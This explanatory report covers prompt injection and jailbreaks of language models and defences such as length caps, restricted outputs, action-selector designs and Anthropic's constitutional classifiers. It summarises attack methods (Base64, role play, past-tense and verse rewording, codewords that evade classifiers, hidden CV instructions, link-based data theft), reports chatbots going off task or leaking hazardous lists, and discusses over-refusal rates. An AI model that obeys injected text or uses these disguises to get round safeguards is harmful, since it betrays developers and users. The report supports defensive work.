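# Disguised and compound user requests to language models, and the defences that limit length, vocabulary and allowed queries

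## How a user's message can redirect a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models to build applications, such as chatbots that answer customers or assistants that book appointments. The developer of an application describes its job in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the application places before the user's message. The model's maker has also trained it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon.

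People who want something outside an application's limits often disguise the request. A reframed request presents a forbidden task as a legitimate one in another setting. A compound question joins an acceptable request to one that the application should refuse. Some messages do both. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) imagine a customer who books a table for six and then, supposedly as part of his dietary preferences, asks for the allergies earlier customers recorded.

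A developer can defend an application by limiting the length of the messages it accepts, narrowing the range of replies it can give, or restricting it to a list of allowed tasks. These limits are crude, but they appeal to developers because of a weakness in how applications pass text to a model.

### One sequence of text

A recruiter's tool for scoring job applications, for example, starts with the developer's instruction telling the model to judge whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and adds the candidate's CV to the end. Software then splits the combined text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and produces. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end and repeats this until the reply is complete.

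Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write this operation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is data from another source, and ‖ means that the application joins the two strings end to end. Because the model receives a single string, whoever writes d writes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer, and can put an instruction there. For example, a job candidate can hide a line in a CV that tells the system to approve the application, and the model may act on it.

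Developers can label parts of the input, for example by wrapping outside text in tags, and model makers train their models to give some parts more weight than others. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers that their messages take precedence over the user's, so they should keep untrusted text out of developer messages. But this precedence is a tendency the model learned in training. The labels are more tokens in the same sequence, and no separate mechanism prevents the model from following an instruction that appears in the wrong part of the input.

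Older software had a problem that looks similar, and engineers solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a search box straight into an SQL query, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and make the database carry out a command. Security engineers call this SQL injection. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which they send the database a command that is complete except for a blank and supply the visitor's text separately. The database engine puts the text into the blank as a value and never interprets it as a command.

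Prompt injection was named after SQL injection, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against the comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the separation between them. A language model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training the model to prioritise instructions over data and marking the data as data are all attempts to add a distinction that the model itself lacks, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

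He prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a privileged component that a less privileged outsider tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He therefore argues that developers should aim to make attacks rarer and less damaging, and should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns that defences can come late, as they did with SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took about a decade of break-ins before better defaults made it rare.

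Protecting a chatbot is harder than protecting the recruiter in the CV example. A CV should contain no instructions, so perfectly separating instructions from data would, in principle, protect the recruiter. But a user's message is supposed to contain instructions, and the application has to follow them within the limits the developer set. Even a model that could identify the author of every token would still have to judge which of the user's requests fall within those limits.

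### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the task its developer or user set. It is direct when the user types it, and indirect when it sits in third-party content that the application feeds to the model, such as a web page, an email or the doctored CV. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should have made it refuse.

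Prompt injection and jailbreaking can occur separately. Someone who gets a tax adviser's chatbot to write limericks has injected a prompt but hasn't jailbroken the model, because safety training doesn't forbid limericks. Someone who coaxes weapon-making instructions out of a general-purpose chatbot with no system prompt has jailbroken the model without displacing any developer's task. Many attacks do both, which is one reason the terms are used inconsistently.

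NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by who carries them out. A "direct prompting attack" comes from the system's main user and includes jailbreaks and direct injection, while indirect injection comes from a third party and often harms the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not distinguish direct from indirect attacks and call them all prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by third parties, so an attack typed by the user does not count.

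Sources also disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software vulnerabilities, classifies it as one. Jacob and colleagues treat it as a separate threat with a different goal. Willison (2024), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since the term appeared in 2022, complained that people keep confusing the two terms.

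A claim that a design "prevents prompt injection" may not cover attacks by the user. Jacob and colleagues make a strong claim of this kind, but they assume that the user is honest and that the attack arrives in outside material such as product reviews or emails, so their guarantee does not cover a user who types the attack. Even Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who use one broad term for both kinds of attack, note that some of their designs stop injections in third-party data but not those in the user's own prompt.

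### Three ways of leaving an attacker less room

If the model cannot reliably identify whose instructions to follow, a developer can put the protection outside the model. David C recommends using ordinary software with fixed rules to limit what the system can do, whatever text reaches the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a stricter aim, that once a model has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for application developers, recommends some version of all three restrictions below.

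An input cap is a fixed limit on the length of a message or the number of turns in a conversation. OpenAI states that limiting the text a user can enter helps to avoid prompt injection, but it offers no measurement. A cap plausibly helps against elaborate disguises, which need space to set up a character or an imaginary situation. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* recommends length limits against these attacks, and also suggests accepting only approved characters or words. But because a cap takes no account of meaning, one tight enough to exclude the nine-word hidden instruction in David C's CV example would also exclude most ordinary questions.

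With a restricted output, the developer limits the model's reply in advance to a number, a yes or no, an enumerated value (one chosen from a finite list that the developer wrote), or a passage of approved text. The attacker's words still reach the model and may influence its reply, but the model cannot repeat them there. Jacob and colleagues, discussing numbers and fixed choices, reason that an integer cannot express a command, so a second model that receives only the integer receives no command to follow. The attacker can still try to make the first model return a wrong value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a tool that collects a month's invoices by having one model read each file and answer only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can write a file that the model wrongly counts as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by putting a real invoice in the file.

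An approved-request list limits what users may ask for. The developer writes down requests that are safe to carry out, and the application matches each incoming message to one of them. In the purest form, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results. They apply it to a furniture shop's chatbot, among other cases. OpenAI suggests a similar design, in which the application sends the customer to the best-matching support article instead of composing an answer. It also mentions menus, which remove free text altogether. An attacker who fools the matching step still gets only an item from the list, which any customer could have requested if the developer chose the items well. The drawback is that customers may have reasonable requests that the developer did not think of.

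A length cap reduces what an attacker can say to the model but does not limit the consequences of a successful attack. The other two restrictions limit what the model can reply or do even if it is fooled. This makes them easier to reason about, provided that the permitted replies and actions are harmless.

### How researchers score a defence

Researchers commonly measure attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes when no one attacks it. In one of their tests, Jacob and colleagues had an assistant arrange meetings by email and planted a marker phrase in every calendar entry to stand for private information. They measured utility as the share of email exchanges that ended with a meeting at a time when both people were free, and the attack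 success rate as the share in which the assistant included the marker phrase in an email.

Attack success rate and utility each mean little alone, since a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. NIST therefore wants researchers to evaluate a defence's competing qualities together and to compare defences on the same chart. Readers also need the undefended system's utility score for comparison, since some tasks are hard for a model even when nobody interferes.

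A false refusal, the rejection of a legitimate request, is the drawback that users notice most directly. False refusals lower utility, but utility can also fall when an application accepts a request and then handles it badly because the restriction withheld something the model needed. Comparing attack success rates between papers takes some care because the denominators differ. For a shopping assistant, Jacob and colleagues counted only the products that the assistant had picked correctly when it was not under attack. This is sensible, but they did not do the same for the calendar.

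The larger problem is the choice of attacks. The simplest test runs a fixed list of known attacks against the defence and counts how many succeed. If a filter blocks messages containing one notorious phrase, and every attack on the list uses that phrase, none will succeed. An attacker who learns about the filter can reword the message, and David C points out that there are endless ways to do so. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST says that researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves. They often do too little of this because it is slow and difficult, and defences that looked very powerful then fail quickly against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

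In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used 21 scenarios to measure how much more often an attacker succeeds when it can make repeated attempts. The attacker was a language model that saw the defending model's responses and changed its approach each round, while the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts. The attack success rate was between 0 and 1% when the researchers counted only the first attempt, and rose to between 8.3 and 19.0% over 15 rounds with the same scenarios and models.

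Some of that rise may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Real attackers can usually try again, so the single-attempt figure overstates the defence's strength whatever caused the rise. Overall rates can also hide large differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, 8.3%, but in one scenario attackers succeeded against it 60% of the time, compared with 7% for each of the two rival models.

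According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attackers defeated most of 12 recent defences, although the majority of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Adaptive attackers are less of a threat to a restriction that holds by construction. A field that accepts only yes or no cannot hold a sentence, however cleverly someone rewords a message, so a developer should check how much damage a wrong yes can do. Jacob and colleagues still ran their attacks to confirm that the success rate was zero. A length cap offers no such guarantee, so a developer who relies on one needs evidence from attacks written to fit within it.

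## Harmful requests presented as legitimate tasks in another setting

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has no narrow job to check requests against. It writes stories, explains chemistry, translates letters and repairs computer programs for anyone who asks. Its main built-in protection is safety training, in which its developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and hopes the model will refuse similar requests later. Presenting a harmful request as a legitimate task in another setting tests whether the model still refuses it.

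The disguises that researchers have tested fall into five rough types:

- Fiction and role play: the user asks the model to play a character or write a scene in which the forbidden content would belong.
- Professional or academic purpose: the user claims to need the content for work, teaching or research.
- Translation or rewriting: the user asks the model to translate or reword harmful material, or puts the request itself into another language or into harmless-sounding terms.
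- Code or mathematics: the user builds the request into a program, a data format or a formal problem, so that the model answers it by completing the exercise.
- Tense or literary form: the user asks about the past instead of the present, or asks in verse.

The same disguise can hide a request about weapons, fraud or self-harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies attacks and harms separately, and applies each attack to every kind of harm it covers.

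### Two proposed causes

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and researchers still use them.

One reason such requests can succeed is that a model has competing objectives. Training rewards it for continuing text plausibly and following instructions as well as for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that makes refusal a poor response by the first two standards. Wei and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. It then answered 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when they asked for a plain greeting instead and 3% when they made the requests directly. They argue that the model follows the harmless-looking instruction about the opening, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation.

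The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. In an attack that used Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not read them. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, since each new ability needs its own safety training.

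Both causes remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could test them only indirectly because they had no access to the inner workings of the companies' models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

### How well the causes explain each disguise

Competing objectives explain role-play attacks better than mismatched generalisation does. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the most successful role-play prompt, taken from a jailbreak-sharing website, worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and 97% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the attack relied on abilities that safety training hadn't covered, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, should have been less vulnerable. But the same prompt never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Claude also had competing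 objectives, so the range of examples in its safety training must have mattered too.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the success of claimed educational and research purposes to competing objectives. This is plausible, because a good purpose is a reason to help. But the explanation treats the answer as a failure of training, which is not always correct. A toxicologist who asks about a poison may deserve an answer that a poisoner should not get. The message doesn't show which of them is asking, and better training would not supply that information.

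Translation can involve either cause. When a user supplies a text and asks the model to translate it, the request draws on the model's training to help with routine tasks. When the request is written in a language that safety training barely covered, mismatched generalisation predicts that the model will answer. Such requests may succeed less often than researchers once thought. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried them on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A keyword check counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, but a language model with stricter scoring instructions counted only 2.7%.

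Code and unusual formats are the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation. One of Wei and colleagues' attacks required the model to reassemble sensitive words from fragments. The attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of requests to Claude v1.3, but failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow such complicated instructions.

Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get a model to answer it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did these things in the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted a success if any version worked. GPT-4o answered 1% of the requests when asked directly, and at least one past-tense version of 88% of them. Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since the first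 version alone succeeded 57% of the time.

Mismatched generalisation seems to explain the weakness, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion could train it away. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a few hundred past-tense requests paired with refusals, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to between 0 and 2% in most versions of the experiment. But questions about the future worked less often than questions about the past, succeeding 61% of the time on GPT-4o. They suggest that safety training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat history as less dangerous.

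Their tests of OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, support the idea about history. In the successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical. It detected the danger but misjudged it, a failure that neither of Wei and colleagues' causes describes well. Most questions about history are harmless, so answering them is a sensible rule, but it fails in these cases.

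### Success rates in recent tests

Most of the figures above are now out of date, as are the highest rates that Wei and colleagues reported. They labelled the answers by hand and found that their strongest combination of techniques worked on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. The developers have since replaced both models several times.

Newer models were still vulnerable to verse in late 2025. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, which succeeded 62% of the time on average with one attempt at each. To check that the effect did not depend on their skill as poets, they had a model convert 1,200 requests from an existing safety test into verse, and these succeeded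 about 43% of the time.

Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed strongly with human labels for 600 of the answers. However, all three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and a response could count as unsafe merely for engaging willingly with a harmful request. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the reported increase over ordinary prose is up to 18 times in the abstract but up to three times in the introduction.

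Some of Anthropic's 2026 models resisted simple persuasion much better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested persuasive requests that the attacker could not revise after seeing a response, and counted an attempt as successful if four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. The requests succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8. The rate rose to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, so newer models are not always safer. On Fable 5.1, an automated search through many variations of a request succeeded less than one percentage point more often than a single persuasive message.

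Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models in a benchmark published in October 2026. They gave the models 264 harmful requests, first directly and then under 11 kinds of attack. A group of language models judged the answers, after the researchers had compared their judgements with human ones. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for direct requests to an average of 18.65% under attack. Role play, fixed templates and wrappers (which enclose the request in another format) were among the most effective attacks. The researchers left out a twelfth attack, from a category called content framing and deception, because their judges could not evaluate it properly, so the average omits a disguise that may be relevant here.

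The increase in unsafe answers also varied widely between models. The three smaller models gave unsafe answers about 21 percentage points more often under attack. If each model counts equally in the overall average, the five larger ones must have shown almost no increase on average. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the direct ones. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including real robustness, a failure to understand the disguised request, and refusals triggered by the disguise. Eight models are too few to establish that size protects a model.

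All these rates depend heavily on how researchers judge the answers and how many attempts they allow. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rate for GPT-4o was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, 65% with another model and 73% with a simple set of rules. When Nguyen and colleagues sent undisguised harmful requests 100 times each, their stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The 88% for GPT-4o, which allowed 20 attempts per request, is therefore not comparable with the 7.63% for Fable 5.1, which is a share of single attempts.

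### Why limits on length and vocabulary help little

A cap on input length would stop only the longest of these attacks, such as long role-play scripts, requests scattered through a long program, and very long prompts filled with examples. Changing a question to the past tense adds only a word or two, and a short poem fits in any message box that accepts ordinary questions, so an attacker blocked by a cap would switch to a shorter disguise like these.

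Vocabulary filters fail against rewording. People testing Anthropic's defences, for example, replaced the names of dangerous substances with the names of harmless ones. A filter could still catch a past-tense request that kept its original vocabulary, but it would also block a history student who used the same words.

Even a more sophisticated filter often fails if it checks only the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked an average of 78% of harmful requests in the present tense, but only 27% of the same requests in the past tense.

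Developers of general assistants cannot use the stricter restrictions either. An assistant that replied only with numbers or approved passages could not write an essay or explain an error in a program. A list of approved requests would have to include most of what people might ask.

### Classifiers that check the request and the answer

Anthropic instead lets the assistant write freely and has other models check the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training generates requests and answers for each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style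 of known jailbreaks, and use the results to train two classifiers.

One classifier reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the assistant produces it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Checking the answer helps against reframed requests because a useful answer must contain the forbidden information in some form, whatever story surrounds it. Both classifiers are language models, which addresses Wei and colleagues' objection to simpler filters, that a weak filter cannot recognise a disguise that only a stronger model can understand.

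Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of their forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much to be usable as a product. Harmless-sounding paraphrases were among the most successful tactics, although Sharma and colleagues think these paraphrases mainly exploited the grading system.

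A revised version, which focused on chemical weapons, was much more practical. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

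The public then tried to break it. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions during one week in February 2025. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Role play was among the successful tactics. Participants had help that real attackers would lack, since an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not fix weaknesses during the test.

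Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that gets answers to only some of the questions also reveals a gap in the protection. Partial successes were common in the public test, where 339 people passed the first question but only four passed the last. Sharma and colleagues defend the goal on the grounds that making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them. This argument is reasonable for chemical weapons, but it does not apply to harms for which one good answer is enough.

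### The second generation

Further testing revealed a weakness in checking the request and the answer separately. An attacker could have the assistant use a code, such as calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

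This made attacks harder but increased the computation needed for checking by half. To reduce it, Cunningham and colleagues gave every conversation a first check that needs little computation and sent only suspicious ones to a more demanding classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the assistant already computes internally as it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

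The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness here is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Checking cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
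| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The claims about refusals and security need more care. Anthropic gets its advertised 87% drop in refusals by comparing the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 paper. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

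The best security figure is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, testers would have expected to find between three and four. The final system is probably stronger, but the evidence is weak because, if attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate.

Nobody in the company's programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody found one for the earlier two-stage version either, until outside experts broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

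An attacker who uses a disguise to get past the classifiers may also get a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The difference between the two suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

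### When the user is telling the truth

Each of these disguises copies something people do honestly. Crime novelists write about murderers, emergency doctors need to know which doses are dangerous, and historians ask about the past. A model that learns to refuse requests in these forms will refuse these people as well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's training experiment shows how quickly this can happen. They also measured how many of 100 harmless requests, on topics similar to the harmful ones, the model refused. Before the extra training, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3% of them. The mildest version of the training raised this to 6%, but the past-tense attack still had a 24% success rate. The versions that nearly eliminated the attack raised refusals of harmless requests to between 22% and 61%. The researchers expect more training data to improve the balance, but on these figures the model had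 partly learned to avoid the topic.

A model can also look safer than it is if it refuses requests because of their disguise. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' tests, but it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train models to reject anything that resembles a known jailbreak, even when the request is benign. They therefore recommend reading robustness scores alongside ability scores.

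Classifiers that assess the content of an answer offer a better compromise. A novelist's poisoning scene can describe fear, suspicion and a body without explaining how to make the poison, so a classifier can in principle allow the scene while blocking instructions for making the poison. Sharma and colleagues found that listing both permitted and forbidden content in the constitution was essential for limiting false refusals.

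The classifiers still block some honest users. The added refusals were more noticeable in conversations about chemistry, but an average over all traffic hides this because most conversations are not about chemistry. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe alone, it also flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did. A researcher who studies defences against chemical weapons may need the very information the classifier is meant to block, and no rewording of the constitution can give it to her while withholding it from an attacker who claims the same job.

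Anthropic handles some of these cases by giving certain users access to models without the classifiers' restrictions. This moves the decision outside the conversation, where someone can check who the user is instead of relying on what they type. It works better for a laboratory that can apply for access than for a novelist or a student with a single question.

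## A shop's chatbot, compound questions and a list of approved requests

A shop's chatbot has a much narrower job than a general assistant, so its developer can work out in advance most of what customers should be able to ask. People have still used such chatbots for other things.

In December 2023, the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a sales chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. According to Upworthy's *Prankster tricks a GM chatbot* (2023), the trouble began when Chris White, a musician and software engineer, went online to look for a new car. He and others noticed that the chatbot would do more than discuss cars, and The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* reported that it helped with computer code. Chris Bakke, a former employee of the social network X, told the chatbot to agree with everything he said. He eventually got it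 to accept one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe worth $76,000, according to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*.

The dealership did not honour the deal, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), so the damage was mostly embarrassment. But a company cannot always disown what its chatbot tells people. Air Canada's chatbot described a partial refund that the airline did not offer, and a customer bought full-price tickets expecting to receive it. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

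### Did Chipotle's chatbot write code?

It is less clear what happened at Chipotle, an American restaurant chain. In March 2026, the head of Docket, which makes software for testing chatbots, published a LinkedIn post that appeared to show the chain's customer service chatbot, Pepper, answering coding questions. CX Foundation accepted the post as genuine and reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem.

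In April, Chipotle spokeswoman Sally Evans told the magazine CIO that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) describes the example as unconfirmed. The magazine asked Chipotle what Pepper ran on and why the company thought the image was fake, but received no reply. The person who had apparently posted the image did not reply either.

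Some of the background supports the denial. Chipotle launched Pepper in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* it runs on a conversation system called Amelia. Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top of mobile app* (2025) described Pepper as one of the company's uses of AI but did not specify what kind. People also seem to fake such images. Nearly identical claims about a McDonald's chatbot spread in April, and a source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence for them.

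Later events are harder to reconcile with the denial. In June, Gizmodo reported that the developer Maksim Soltan had worked out how Pepper's chat window exchanged messages with the system behind it, and had written software that let other programs do the same. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, connected Pepper to a coding tool in this way and called the result ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle quickly changed its product to prevent this. If ChipotlAI Max wrote code as its maker claimed, Pepper must have been using a generative model by June. That would contradict Chipotle's description of Pepper unless the company had changed the system since April, but it would not show that the image posted in March was genuine.

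The weakness is real, regardless of what happened at Chipotle. Amazon's customers had posted examples of its chatbot writing code and giving a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO reproduced this behaviour.

Soltan's software bypassed the chat window, so it would also have bypassed any limit that existed only there, such as a maximum length for the text box. A company that wants to restrict its chatbot therefore has to enforce the limits on its own servers.

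### What misuse costs the company

Companies usually pay for the tokens their chatbots process. Nik Kale, a security specialist whom CIO interviewed, estimates that an ordinary question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a program more than 2,000. If 5% of conversations each used ten times as many tokens as an ordinary one, they would account for about a third of the total.

Other people the magazine interviewed doubt that this matters much. Justin St-Maurice, a consultant, points out that anyone who wants free help with code can open a free ChatGPT account. Nader Henein, an analyst, says most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models. These are all opinions and estimates, and the cost to a particular shop depends on its contract.

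The law may not deter people either. Lawyers told Gizmodo that using a public chatbot for something off-topic was very unlikely to count as criminal hacking, although publishing instructions for others to copy was riskier. Chipotle could sue for breach of its terms of use, but it would struggle to put a figure on its losses.

Most companies try to keep a chatbot on topic by describing its job in the system prompt. Kale calls this "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". Ian Jacobs, an analyst quoted by CX Foundation, recommends enforcing the limits in the product as well as in the prompt.

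### A furniture shop's chatbot

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use an imaginary furniture retailer to work out how a developer could do this. The shop's chatbot answers questions about opening hours, promotions, assembly and product sizes. It also does things customers could do themselves on the website, such as returning an item, cancelling an order or arranging furniture installation. For general questions, the application finds relevant passages in the company's documents and gives them to the model. For specific questions, such as the price of a certain sofa, the model uses a tool, which is ordinary software that looks up the answer.

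The researchers think an attacker is unlikely to hide instructions in the shop's documents, as long as they do not include product reviews. Employees write the documents, so the company could presumably find out who was responsible. A customer might also try to return somebody else's order, but the shop can prevent this by making each customer log in and giving the chatbot access only to that customer's records.

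That leaves the customer's message, which could do harm in two ways. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting in a prompt that makes the chatbot look up the customer's data and add it to a web address. If the customer clicks the link, or the chat window loads an image from that address, the attacker receives the data. A user might also get the chatbot to write something silly or insulting and then publish it, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a "screenshot attack". They give the Chevrolet exchange as an example. In healthcare and finance, a chatbot that mentions a competitor may break advertising rules.

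They conclude that the shop's largest problem is limiting the chatbot to furniture. That holds for people who want free code, but not for every screenshot attack. Bakke and the Chevrolet chatbot were discussing the sale of a car, which was the chatbot's proper subject. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery company DPD asked its chatbot for a poem about how bad DPD was, which was arguably on topic too.

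### One verdict for a whole message

The simplest restriction that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider is a topic classifier, a filter that decides whether each message is related to furniture. The application passes related messages to the chatbot and refuses to answer the rest. The researchers expect some false refusals but no severe loss of usefulness.

A compound question can defeat this design. Suppose a customer asks for the price of a sofa and, in the same message, for a Python program. The classifier can give only one verdict on the whole message. If it accepts the message because the sofa question is related to furniture, the chatbot receives both requests and may well write the program.

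Under a stricter rule, where the classifier accepts a message only if all of it concerns furniture, the shop would refuse to tell the customer the price of the sofa, which it had no reason to withhold. It would also refuse a woman who mentions that she needs a table in time for her daughter's wedding. Honest people often include details unrelated to their question, and a classifier has no simple way to tell these from a second request.

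The stricter rule wouldn't stop reframed requests either. Someone who wants a sorting program can ask for one that sorts sofas by price, and then the entire message is about furniture.

Developers often use a language model as the classifier because it handles unusual wording better. But an attacker can then write instructions for the classifier as well as the chatbot. A second model also adds cost and delay. Gary Longsine, a security executive, suggested to CIO that companies could reduce the delay by checking a message while the chatbot works on it.

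A poor filter can block harmless requests and also let harmful ones through. According to Fast Company, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing, but then gave a detailed list of places to obtain dangerous chemicals. Amazon was reportedly using a simple keyword filter at the time, which is cruder than the classifier Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have in mind.

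### When both requests are on topic

Splitting the message and classifying each part would catch the request for a Python program, but it would not help with the compound questions in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' other example, an assistant that books tables and appointments.

One example is the request for earlier customers' allergies described at the start of the report. In the other, a user reserves a table for three and asks whether his friend John has any bookings that week, claiming to be planning a surprise party. An employee could use the same method to find out a colleague's schedule.

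A question about John's bookings is about bookings, so a topic classifier should accept it even on its own, but the user has no right to the answer. Whether a user may see a record depends on who is asking and whose record it is, so the developer can have the database refuse to release other people's records whatever the message contains. The developer can also leave such questions off the list of requests the assistant can handle.

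### Matching a message to an approved request

This second option is the action-selector pattern, in which the model only picks actions from the developer's list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare it to a switch statement, code that chooses between several prepared branches. Their example is a chatbot with three actions: giving the customer a link to their last order, directing them to the page for changing a password, or directing them to the page for changing payment details. Because the model never receives the results of these actions, text in them cannot influence what it does next.

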